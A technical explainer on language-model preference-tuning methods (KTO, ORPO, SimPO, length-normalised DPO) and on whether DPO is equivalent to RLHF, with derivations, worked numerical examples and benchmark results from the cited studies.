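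The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small artificial experiment by Azar and colleagues in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. But overfitting is not always harmful. Zephyr ranked its training pairs perfectly after one pass of DPO, yet its benchmark scores were best after three. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that even a policy with zero IPO loss gives the rejected answer the higher probability if the reference model favours that answer by more than IPO's fixed target gap.

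### KTO: learning from single ratings

DPO needs two answers to the same prompt, but users of a chatbot usually leave a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) can learn from these ratings. It computes

v = σ(β × (log[π(y | x) / πref(y | x)] − z₀))

where z₀ is a baseline, an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference model. The loss is λ_D × (1 − v) for a desirable answer and λ_U × v for an undesirable one, so training raises the first kind above the baseline and pushes the second kind below it. The two λ weights can compensate for a dataset with far more of one kind than the other, according to *SLIME* (2026).

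KTO is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes relative to a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. KTO takes the reference point and the diminishing effect of large gains from this theory. Weighting losses more heavily is optional, and the usual default gives desirable and undesirable answers the same weight.

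*KTO* (2024) tested the method on Llama-7B by discarding 90% of the desirable answers from a dataset of pairs, which left most undesirable answers without a partner. The resulting model matched or outperformed one trained with DPO on the complete pairs. With Llama models of 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO without prior SFT was also competitive with SFT followed by KTO. No other method tested was competitive with its own SFT version when SFT was skipped.

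### ORPO: one stage and no reference model

DPO still requires an SFT stage and a reference model. *ORPO*, short for odds ratio preference optimization, removes both by adding a preference term to the SFT loss and training the base model once. *RainbowPO* (2024) gives the loss as

L = −log p(chosen) − λ × log σ(log odds(chosen) − log odds(rejected))

where odds = p / (1 − p), and p is the answer's probability per token, averaged geometrically so that length does not matter. The first term imitates the chosen answer and λ sets the strength of the second, which separates it from the rejected one.

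ORPO uses odds because a base model has not yet adapted to the format of the answers, and pushing the rejected ones down too hard could do damage. If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.5, the rejected answer's probability must fall to 0.18 for their log probabilities to differ by 1, but only to 0.27 for their log odds to differ by 1. SimPO, published two months after ORPO, also works without a reference model but keeps the separate SFT stage.

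## SimPO: dropping the reference model as well

SimPO removes the reference model that DPO kept and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token under the policy alone. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) give two reasons for this choice. DPO's reward differs from the quantity that guides the model when it generates text, and a log-probability summed over a whole answer depends on the answer's length.

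### Reward and likelihood can disagree

DPO's implicit reward is relative to the reference model, but the trained model generates text using only its own probabilities, which can rank two answers differently. Suppose the reference model gives two ten-token answers log-probabilities of −12 (chosen) and −8 (rejected), and DPO moves them to −11 and −9. The implicit reward is then higher for the chosen answer, but the trained model is still about seven times as likely to write the rejected one. Meng and colleagues found that, among the UltraFeedback training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly, almost half had a higher average log-probability for the rejected answer.

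The disagreement comes from the KL penalty, which by design gives weight to the reference model's probabilities, and not from an error in DPO's derivation. In the earlier three-answer example, the best policy at β = 1 gives answer C the highest implicit reward but answer B the highest probability.

The claim that average log-probability guides generation is also only roughly true. Beam search, which looks for high-probability answers, often ranks candidates by this average. But for their two main benchmarks, Meng and colleagues either sampled tokens at random or took the most likely token at each step. Their argument is a reason to try a different reward, but the evidence for SimPO is mainly experimental.

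### The problem with sums

The simplest reward without a reference model would be the answer's total log-probability. Suppose the chosen answer has 20 tokens and a total of −16, and the rejected answer has 10 tokens and a total of −9. The rejected answer's reward is higher by 7, although the chosen answer's tokens have a slightly higher average log-probability under the policy (−0.8 against −0.9).

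Training on sums would have to raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one by a factor of about 1,100 just to equalise the totals. When the chosen answer is the shorter one, its sum tends to be higher already, so the model learns little from the pair. Over many pairs, the model learns to inflate the probabilities of long answers.

DPO has less of this problem because the reference model's log-probability also falls with length, and subtracting it cancels much of the effect. But DPO's updates still add up over tokens, so longer answers tend to influence training more.

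### The SimPO loss

SimPO divides each log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer, written |y|. The loss for one preference pair is

L = −log σ(β × log π(chosen) / |chosen| − β × log π(rejected) / |rejected| − γ)

In the example, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the rewards are 2 × (−0.8) = −1.6 and 2 × (−0.9) = −1.8. The gap of 0.2 minus the margin of 1 is −0.8, so the loss is −log σ(−0.8) = 1.17. Training therefore still widens the gap, even though the policy already ranks the two answers correctly. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.60 and the gradient about a third smaller.

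In SimPO, β only scales differences in average log-probability into differences in reward. Unlike DPO's β, it is not a KL weight, because SimPO has no reference model from which to measure drift. Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2 to 2.5, far above DPO's usual 0.1, because per-token averages differ much less than totals.

The target margin γ (gamma) is the amount by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token must be γ/β = 0.5 higher, which makes a typical token in it about 1.65 times as likely as one in the rejected answer. Statisticians call such a term a home advantage in Bradley–Terry models. Here it counts against the chosen answer, so if both answers have the same reward, the formula gives the chosen one only a σ(−1) ≈ 27% chance of winning.

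SimPO's loss keeps favoring a wider gap between the rewards of the two responses after the gap reaches the margin, though more weakly as the gap grows. IPO's loss instead penalizes a gap that exceeds its target.

### Results against DPO

Meng and colleagues tested SimPO on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, each in two settings. In the base setting, they followed Zephyr's recipe of SFT and then preference training on UltraFeedback. In the instruct setting, they started from the chat versions that Mistral and Meta released. They had each model write five answers to every UltraFeedback prompt, scored the answers with the reward model PairRM, and paired the best answer with the worst.

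They used two main benchmarks, both with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4 Turbo's own answers. Arena-Hard compares a model's answers to 500 technical problems with those of an older GPT-4. The table shows win rates in per cent, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2: before | DPO | SimPO | Arena-Hard: before | DPO | SimPO |
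|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 21.5 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 32.1 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 44.7 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

SimPO beat DPO in all eight comparisons, by 3.8 to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, the two methods never differed by more than 0.3 points out of ten.

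Length may explain part of the Arena-Hard result, because that benchmark does not correct for it. SimPO's answers were 25% longer than DPO's in the setting with the largest gain (Llama 3, base) and 5% shorter in the setting with the smallest gain (Llama 3, instruct).

Better data narrowed some of the differences between DPO and SimPO. When the researchers relabelled the Llama 3 instruct data with a stronger reward model, ArmoRM, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose to 48.2% for DPO and 53.7% for SimPO. Without the correction, both scored 47.5%. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, SimPO led DPO 72.4% to 67.8% on AlpacaEval 2 but only 59.1% to 58.9% on Arena-Hard.

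Nearly all of this evidence depends on AI judges. The exception is Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on user votes, where SimPO training moved Gemma 2 9B from 36th to 25th place. That made it the highest-ranked model under 10 billion parameters in September 2024. Users therefore preferred the trained model to the original, but this result is not a comparison of SimPO with DPO.

The results also depend on tuning. Meng and colleagues tuned every method and reported its best result, but they tried twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO, which gave SimPO more chances of a high score. SimPO's best γ ranged from 0.3 to 1.6 across the four experimental settings. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reports that SimPO's performance collapsed with β = 0.1 and three passes over the data,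 so a developer can't simply reuse DPO's hyperparameters. Independent comparisons are less favourable to SimPO. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), for instance, it gained about a point less than DPO on average.

### Which parts of SimPO matter

To find out where the improvement came from, Meng and colleagues removed one part of the loss at a time. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

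| Method | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without the margin (γ = 0) | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| SimPO with sums instead of averages | 11.9 | 19.1 |

Averaging mattered most. Without it, SimPO scored below DPO in both settings and produced long, repetitive text. On held-out data, the rank correlation between answer length and a model's average log-probability was 0.82 for SimPO with sums instead of averages, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO.

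The margin helped less, especially in the instruct setting. As the researchers raised γ, the policy ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose at first and then fell. Ranking existing answers better therefore did not always lead the policy to write better new ones. A larger margin also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers.

When training Llama 3 8B on eight H100 GPUs, SimPO also cut run time by about 20% and peak memory per GPU by about 10%, compared with a standard DPO implementation that keeps both models loaded. A developer using DPO can avoid the extra memory use by computing the reference model's log-probabilities in advance, but that still takes computing time.

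### What limits drift?

In RLHF and DPO, the reference model and β determine how far the policy should move. SimPO's loss contains nothing equivalent. Meng and colleagues argue that three factors keep drift small: a low learning rate, preference data that covers many subjects and tasks, and the ability of large language models to learn from new data without forgetting much. They measured the KL divergence from the starting model on held-out chosen answers and found it reasonably small. Raising β reduced it further, though less than with DPO. They acknowledge that a model could, in principle, reach a low loss while its answers get worse.

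The SimPO researchers' later experiments show that results depend heavily on the learning rate. After they released their Llama 3 models, users reported that performance had fallen on tests of mathematics and knowledge. The researchers then repeated the training at lower learning rates.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
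| Learning rate 0.0000004 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| Learning rate 0.0000005 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| Learning rate 0.000001 (released) | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |

The released model had the best chat score but had lost 21 points in maths. Halving the learning rate preserved nearly all of its maths ability but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by 9 points. A low learning rate can therefore partly replace a KL penalty, but the developer has to find the right value by testing abilities that the loss does not measure. The safe range also depends on the model, since Gemma 2 9B's maths and knowledge scores stayed almost unchanged at all three rates the researchers tried.

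A reference model does not always prevent a loss of maths accuracy either. In the original Llama 3 instruct experiment, which used a different version of the maths test, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and to 50.7% with SimPO. With the ArmoRM labels, adding an SFT term to SimPO's loss raised maths accuracy from 55.7% to 64.1% but lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 53.7% to 41.4%.

### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

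Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, whereas Meng and colleagues offered no such derivation for SimPO. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, supply one. They replace the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over different answers:

expected reward + α × H(π), where H(π) = −Σ π(y | x) × log π(y | x)

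The number α (alpha) sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this objective is

π*(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

This is the formula behind DPO without the reference model's probability. Solving for the reward gives r = α log π* + α log Z. As in DPO, the Z terms cancel, leaving the loss

L = −log σ(α log π(chosen) − α log π(rejected))

This is SimPO with sums instead of averages and no margin. Çağatan and Akgün say that averaging and the margin are practical additions that do not follow from the derivation. But the version without averaging did worse than DPO, so the theory does not explain why SimPO works as well as it does.

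In this derivation, the method gives up the penalty for drifting from the reference model and rewards entropy instead. Rewarding entropy is equivalent to penalising drift from a reference model that gives every answer equal probability, which for real text would produce random strings of tokens. In the three-answer example, with scores of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy is (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) with an entropy reward and α = 1, instead of (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) with a KL penalty and β = 1.

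Çağatan and Akgün tested what happens when reinforcement learning uses this objective online. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using an algorithm called RLOO that, like GRPO, needs no value network. Some runs used the usual KL penalty. In the others, the reward was

r(x, y) − (β / |y|) × log π(y | x)

The second term is the entropy bonus, divided by length so that the policy could not increase it by writing longer answers. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones.

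With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of 0.000001. With the entropy bonus, the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models over-optimised at that rate, meaning the reward model's score no longer reflected the quality of the summaries. Both trained stably at a tenth of that rate, but the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well without the entropy bonus, so the bonus does not explain its stability. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at a twentieth of the original rate and never beat its SFT starting point.

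Çağatan and Akgün explain that a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, which pulls the policy back. The entropy term does not use a reference model, and it raises the reward for answers as they become less likely under the policy. Reversing the entropy term's sign prevented over-optimisation in the smallest model but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The experiments cover one task and one family of small models, with a single run per setting. They do not test SimPO, which trains on a fixed dataset.

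The researchers suggest that SimPO works offline because the fixed pairs and the margin partly replace the reference model. During DPO training of the smallest model, the reference model's contribution to the reward gap stayed within a fairly narrow range, so a constant could roughly replace it. When they trained the same model with SimPO at a learning rate of 0.000001, which suits DPO, it over-optimised with every margin they tried, and larger margins made this worse. SimPO worked well at a fifth of that rate. This supports Meng and colleagues' view that a low learning rate limits drift, but suggests that SimPO tolerates a smaller range of rates than DPO.

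### Keeping the reference model but averaging

A developer can also restore the reference model without giving up averages. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, add a penalty to SimPO's loss. For each answer they take the geometric mean of its token probabilities, then add the means for the chosen and rejected answers. The penalty is

λ × (log[sum under the policy / sum under the reference model])²

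where λ sets its strength. If training halves both means, the penalty is 0.48λ. If the chosen answer gains exactly what the rejected one loses, it is zero. On UltraFeedback, the penalty pushed rejected answers down further without making the chosen ones less likely than under plain SimPO.

Length-normalised DPO makes a simpler change. It keeps DPO's comparison with the reference model but divides each log-ratio by the answer's length:

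L = −log σ(β × log[π(chosen) / πref(chosen)] / |chosen| − β × log[π(rejected) / πref(rejected)] / |rejected|)

In the example with a 20-token chosen answer and a 10-token rejected one, suppose the reference model gives them log-probabilities of −18 and −8, and after training, the policy gives them −16 and −9. The average log-ratios per token are 2/20 = 0.1 and −1/10 = −0.1, so with β = 2 the reward gap is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51.

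Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, point out that this resembles SimPO with a different margin for each pair. The margin is β times the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities under the reference model. In the example it is 2 × (−0.9 + 0.8) = −0.2, so the loss requires a smaller gap because the reference model gave the rejected answer a higher average log-probability. When the chosen answer has the higher average, the loss requires a wider gap. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that this could make training less sensitive to wrong labels, since it puts less emphasis on pairs where the label contradicts the reference model.

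Results for length-normalised DPO help to separate the effect of averaging from that of dropping the reference model. In Meng and colleagues' base setting with Mistral-7B, it scored 21.0% on AlpacaEval 2, close to SimPO's 21.5% and well above DPO's 15.1%, so averaging alone could account for nearly all of SimPO's advantage there. In the instruct setting, however, it scored 21.7%, below both DPO (26.8%) and SimPO (32.1%). Meng and colleagues attribute the difference to a strong length bias in the base setting's data, whereas chosen and rejected answers in the instruct setting had similar lengths.

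Ahrabian and colleagues compared DPO, length-normalised DPO and SimPO on Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, scoring the answers with a separate reward model. At their best settings, the methods had similar average scores. Compared with DPO, length-normalised DPO shortened answers by 16% and reduced the KL divergence from the SFT model by 26%. SimPO shortened them by 23% and reduced the divergence by 21%. Moving from the best settings to merely good ones lowered DPO's performance much more than the others'. The researchers recommend length-normalised DPO where drift from the starting model is a concern.

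Several developers have adopted this compromise. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that length-normalised DPO was the only one of the three methods to improve on the starting model overall. Lambert notes that Liquid AI used it for LFM2 in 2025. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a recent version with β = 5.

That value is not comparable to DPO's usual 0.1 because the log-ratio is divided by the answer's length. With β = 5, the total log-ratio has a weight of 0.05 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 500-token answer. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) warn that matching the sizes of the two coefficients does not make the KL regularisation equal. Length-normalised DPO still measures change against the reference model, but β no longer has the exact meaning it had in the RLHF objective.

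## Is DPO equivalent to RLHF?

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that DPO trains a model on human preferences "without reinforcement learning or loss of generality". By this they mean that DPO and RLHF would reach the same policy if training were perfect. The two methods may still pass through different policies during training and give different results on a limited dataset.

One developer might fit a reward model to some comparisons and then find the policy that maximises expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, while another minimises DPO's loss on the same comparisons. They get the same policy if the reward model and the policy are flexible enough to represent any scores, and the dataset contains enough comparisons to determine the score differences among all the answers. If the judges also follow the Bradley–Terry model, this shared policy is the best one for their true scores.

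### Judges who do not fit the Bradley–Terry model

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes two common violations of the Bradley–Terry assumption: preferences that run in a cycle, and judges who want different things. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 73% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so RLHF and DPO would both leave the reference model unchanged.

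Both methods can also go wrong when judges have different preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are two or more types of user, no method can learn from comparisons alone, without information about who made them, which answer has the higher average score. For example, suppose 90% of users score a short answer 1 point above a long one and 10% score it 10 points below. The long answer has the higher average, by 0.1 points, but the short one wins about 66% of comparisons.

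DPO and RLHF share these failures. Both fit the comparisons with the same loss, so with flexible enough models they learn the same wrong scores and the same policy.

### Answers missing from the data

DPO's loss depends only on the answers in the preference pairs. In the three-answer example with β = 1, suppose the dataset compares only A and B. The policy (0.28, 0.38, 0.34) then has the same loss as one that gives C 90% of the probability, as long as B is still about 1.36 times as likely as A.

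A reward model trained on this dataset would get no information about C either. But in RLHF the policy samples C during training, and the KL penalty lowers the reward if C has become much more likely than it is under the reference model. Raheja and Pochhi explain that DPO enforces its KL limit only at the optimum, not during training. This is one argument for training on fresh answers.

### A policy that cannot express the scores

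A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers, so it may be unable to represent the best policy exactly. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) study this case in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*. An estimator is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the truth. DPO then finds the closest fit it can, which depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the dataset.

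The main example has three answers, A, B and C, which we can score 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to 1, e^θ and e^(−θ). Raising θ makes B more likely and C less likely, so B and C can't both be more likely than A.

If nearly all the comparisons are between A and B, DPO raises θ to match the 73% of judges who prefer B. This lowers the probability of C, the best answer. The table shows the results at β = 2.

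| Policy | A | B | C | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between A and B | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.88 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between B and C | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.09 |
| RLHF with accurate scores | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1.13 |

In the second row, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited comparisons from judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model. Nor would a broader reference model, because the current one already gives every answer a substantial probability.

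RLHF avoids the problem because its separate reward model does not share the policy's limits, but that model has to learn the scores accurately. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a smaller error for RLHF than for DPO when preferences depart slightly from Bradley–Terry, but the result assumes a reward model flexible enough to come very close to the true scores. Without that flexibility, both methods degrade at about the same rate.

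A policy with one parameter is an extreme case, and Gopalan and colleagues' theory covers only small movements away from the reference model. They also tested a remedy, AuxDPO, on real models. It adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training answer to account for the part of the score that the policy cannot represent. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in score that would leave RLHF's best policy the same.

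The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before this training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. Misspecification may therefore matter in practice. However, the comparison included no model trained with RLHF, so it does not show that AuxDPO came closer to RLHF's policy.

### Must the best policy prefer the chosen answer?

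Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, propose a further condition. They hold that the two methods are equivalent only if RLHF's best policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair. The formula for the best policy shows when this fails:

log[π\*(chosen) / π\*(rejected)] = log[πref(chosen) / πref(rejected)] + [r(chosen) − r(rejected)] / β

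If the reference model gives the rejected answer a much higher probability than the preferred one and β is large, the difference in reward may be too small to make the preferred answer more likely.

This happens in the original three-answer example at β = 2. The reference model makes A six times as likely as C (0.6 against 0.1), so the first term for C against A is −1.79. The scores differ by 2, so the second term is 2/2 = 1. The best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20, so A remains more than twice as likely as C even though 88% of judges prefer C to A. At β = 1 the second term is 2, just enough to put C ahead.

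DPO reaches the same policy, however. At (0.44, 0.36, 0.20), the implicit reward of C exceeds that of A by 2 × [log(0.20/0.1) − log(0.44/0.6)] = 2. This gap equals the true score difference and implies that C wins 88% of comparisons. The average DPO loss on comparisons between A and C is 0.43 at a gap of 1, 0.37 at a gap of 2 and 0.41 at a gap of 3, so moving the gap away from 2 in either direction raises the loss.

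Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because part of their proof includes only the comparisons that the chosen answer won. They start from RLHF's best policy, make the chosen answer slightly more likely and show that DPO's loss falls. This is correct if that answer wins every recorded comparison, but the loss would then also keep falling at β = 1, where their condition holds. DPO moves away from RLHF's best policy because the labels are one-sided, and a reward model trained on the same labels would also keep widening the gap between its scores for the two answers.

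In an appendix, they accept that DPO's algebra is valid whichever answer the best policy makes more likely, and that RLHF also ends up making the rejected answer more likely in these cases. They regard this as a legitimate trade-off in RLHF but a hidden failure in DPO. A better reading is that the methods share an optimum, which can rank a pair wrongly. This matters to developers, who might expect preference training to make every chosen answer more likely than the rejected one. A smaller β or a better reference model would help with either method.

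Yang and colleagues also tested poor reference models. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of a dataset, then ran preference training on the rest. DPO's length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their method adds a margin to DPO's loss, and the margin is larger for answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. Its win rates were 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. The margin clearly helped, but they did not run RLHF from the same starting points, so the experiment can't show that RLHF would have avoided the problem.

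### Do the updates become too weak?

DPO's updates weaken as they raise the chosen answer's probability, and Yang and colleagues also argue that the policy can get stuck before it ranks the pair correctly.

The updates do weaken, because a pair's weight falls from 0.5 as its implicit reward gap grows. For C to become as likely as A at β = 2, the gap must reach 2 × 1.79 = 3.58, where a comparison that C won has a weight of only 0.03. But in this example the policy should stop at a gap of 2, where the updates from comparisons that C won cancel out those from comparisons that A won.

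Weak updates can leave a pair misranked if training stops too early, even when the best policy would rank it correctly. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows that the policy ranks a pair correctly only once DPO's loss on it falls to −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer minus that for the chosen one. With β = 0.1, the loss must drop from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.31 if c is 10, and to 0.007 if c is 50. Differences of this size are common between long answers.

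### How well trained policies rank answers

The same paper measured ranking accuracy, its term for how often a trained model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the open models it tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets.

The researchers compared these results with the accuracy of the policy that is optimal under both RLHF and DPO. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, this policy multiplies the reference model's ratio of chosen to rejected probability by (α / (1 − α))^(1/β). They calculated its accuracy on AlpacaFarm, a dataset that records how raters split on each pair. This accuracy depends on β, so the table gives the median over a range of β values.

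| Model | Actual ranking accuracy | Ideal ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 42% | 99% |
| Tülu 2 7B (DPO) | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat (RLHF) | 40% | 99% |

Length explains some of the shortfall. Averaging per token raised the actual figures to 53% or 54%, but the ideal ones were still between 73% and 98%.

This is poor evidence that DPO falls short of RLHF, because Llama 2 Chat did no better than the DPO models. The models may also never have trained on these comparisons. To rule that out, the researchers ran DPO on Anthropic's preference data and measured accuracy on the training pairs. When Pythia-2.8B's validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the gap on pairs already in the right order.

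The ideal figures suggest that the shared optimum would rank nearly every pair correctly, but Yang and colleagues calculated that it would get 45.5% of pairs wrong for Llama 3 8B Instruct at β = 0.1. Much of the disagreement comes from how each group estimated the score differences. Where raters were unanimous, the ranking study used a preference probability just below 1, which implies a very large difference and may make the ideal accuracy too high. The average difference in Yang and colleagues' data was only about 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry would mean judges barely had a preference. Their figure therefore mostly counts pairs in which the reference model favours the rejected answer. These estimates don't establish how often the optimum itself would rank pairs incorrectly.

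### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar answers

A model trained with DPO can also score answers with its implicit reward. In theory, this reward matches a separate reward model's given unlimited data, but the two can generalise differently when data is limited.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained separate reward models and DPO's implicit rewards on the same comparisons, using Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and Mistral-7B. They trained on one of three datasets at a time and tested on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate, with the separate reward model ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the separate reward model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's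 accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower.

They then changed one thing at a time with the smaller Gemma model. In one test, a different model wrote the answers to the same prompts. In the other, the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles. The implicit reward did worse in both.

Learning to score answers evidently does not require learning to write them. This counts against one suggested explanation, that DPO sets the model a harder task because a DPO policy must learn to write good answers while a reward model only has to recognise them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a puzzle for which checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Given a graph, the model had to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new graphs, Pythia-1B used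 its implicit reward to pick the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model, but it could not produce a single valid route itself.

Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to the implicit reward's greater dependence on an answer's exact wording. A separate reward model computes its score from the hidden state, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings, so training that raises the score of one answer usually raises the scores of its paraphrases too. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. If a chosen answer begins with "Yes" and a paraphrase begins with "Certainly", the two words compete for the same position, and making "Yes" more likely can make "Certainly" less likely.

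They showed this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers that agreed and four rejected ones that disagreed, and trained four small models. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward models still ranked perfectly, but the implicit rewards were correct only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so training had reversed the ranking.

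The effect was less extreme with ordinary data. The researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, then had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French and Spanish. Separate reward models usually ranked these versions more accurately than implicit rewards did. But when the subject changed to mathematics or code, implicit rewards were as accurate or more so. So Lin and colleagues' result does not extend to every kind of unfamiliar data. The two studies also differ on familiar chat data, where Razin and colleagues found separate reward models consistently more accurate.

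### Does a good writer need to be a good scorer?

Defenders of DPO can reply that these tests measure the wrong thing, because users see the answers a policy writes, not the probabilities it assigns to answers it did not write. A policy that has made one good phrasing less likely can still write another. The paper that measured ranking accuracy does not recommend it as a measure of quality either. In its experiment with Pythia-2.8B, trained with DPO and judged by GPT-4, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first, but later in training ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

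The reply is convincing if the policy is used only to generate text, but weaker if its implicit reward is also used to choose the data for the next round of training. Lin and colleagues tested this by running DPO repeatedly on Gemma-2B, with new answers in each round. After the first round, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 10.1%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% when a separate reward model was used to label the new answers, but only to 11.1% when the DPO model's implicit reward was used instead.

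## Must the model learn from its own fresh answers?

In PPO, the model being trained learns from answers it freshly generates, and a separate reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO uses neither fresh answers nor a separate reward model, so comparing the two methods can't show which difference matters.

Researchers can separate the two because DPO's loss works on any pair of answers. In online DPO, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model or an AI judge picks a better and a worse one, and a DPO update on that pair adjusts the policy before it samples again.

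| Method | Training answers | Who labels or scores them | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed before training | People, an AI judge or a reward model | DPO |
| Online DPO | Fresh from the policy | A reward model or an AI judge | DPO |
| PPO, GRPO | Fresh from the policy | A reward model, an AI judge or an automatic check | Policy gradient |

In experiments that change one thing at a time, RLHF's advantage mostly comes from training on the model's own fresh answers. But the answers can come from a slightly earlier version of the model, and they need good labels. Training on a fixed dataset can still produce large gains.

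### Answers the data does not cover

When DPO trains only on comparisons between A and B, it can raise the probability of C, as in the earlier three-answer example. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can happen even when DPO has learned the rewards of A and B almost perfectly.

Suppose the reference model always answers A or B, never C. Let β be 1, and let the implicit rewards of A and B both be 0.05 too low. The loss does not change, because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards. But the policy gives A and B only e^(−0.05) ≈ 95% of their ideal probabilities, and the remaining 5% goes to C. No comparison shows whether C is any good. The KL divergence from the reference model is infinite, because the policy sometimes gives an answer that the reference model never does.

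In RLHF, the KL penalty limits this drift. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference model can raise the expected score by at most 2R. The best policy's KL divergence from the reference model therefore cannot exceed 2R/β, because beyond that the penalty would outweigh the gain. With R = 2 and β = 0.1, the limit is 40.

Song and colleagues use this limit to compare how much the data must cover for DPO and for RLHF. They measure coverage by the largest ratio of a policy's probability for an answer to the reference model's. DPO's guarantee requires this ratio to be moderate for every possible policy, while RLHF's requires that only for policies within the KL limit. The contrast is less stark in practice, because a real language model gives every answer at least a tiny probability, which keeps the divergence finite. Song and colleagues also acknowledge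 that the ratio can be very large even within the limit.

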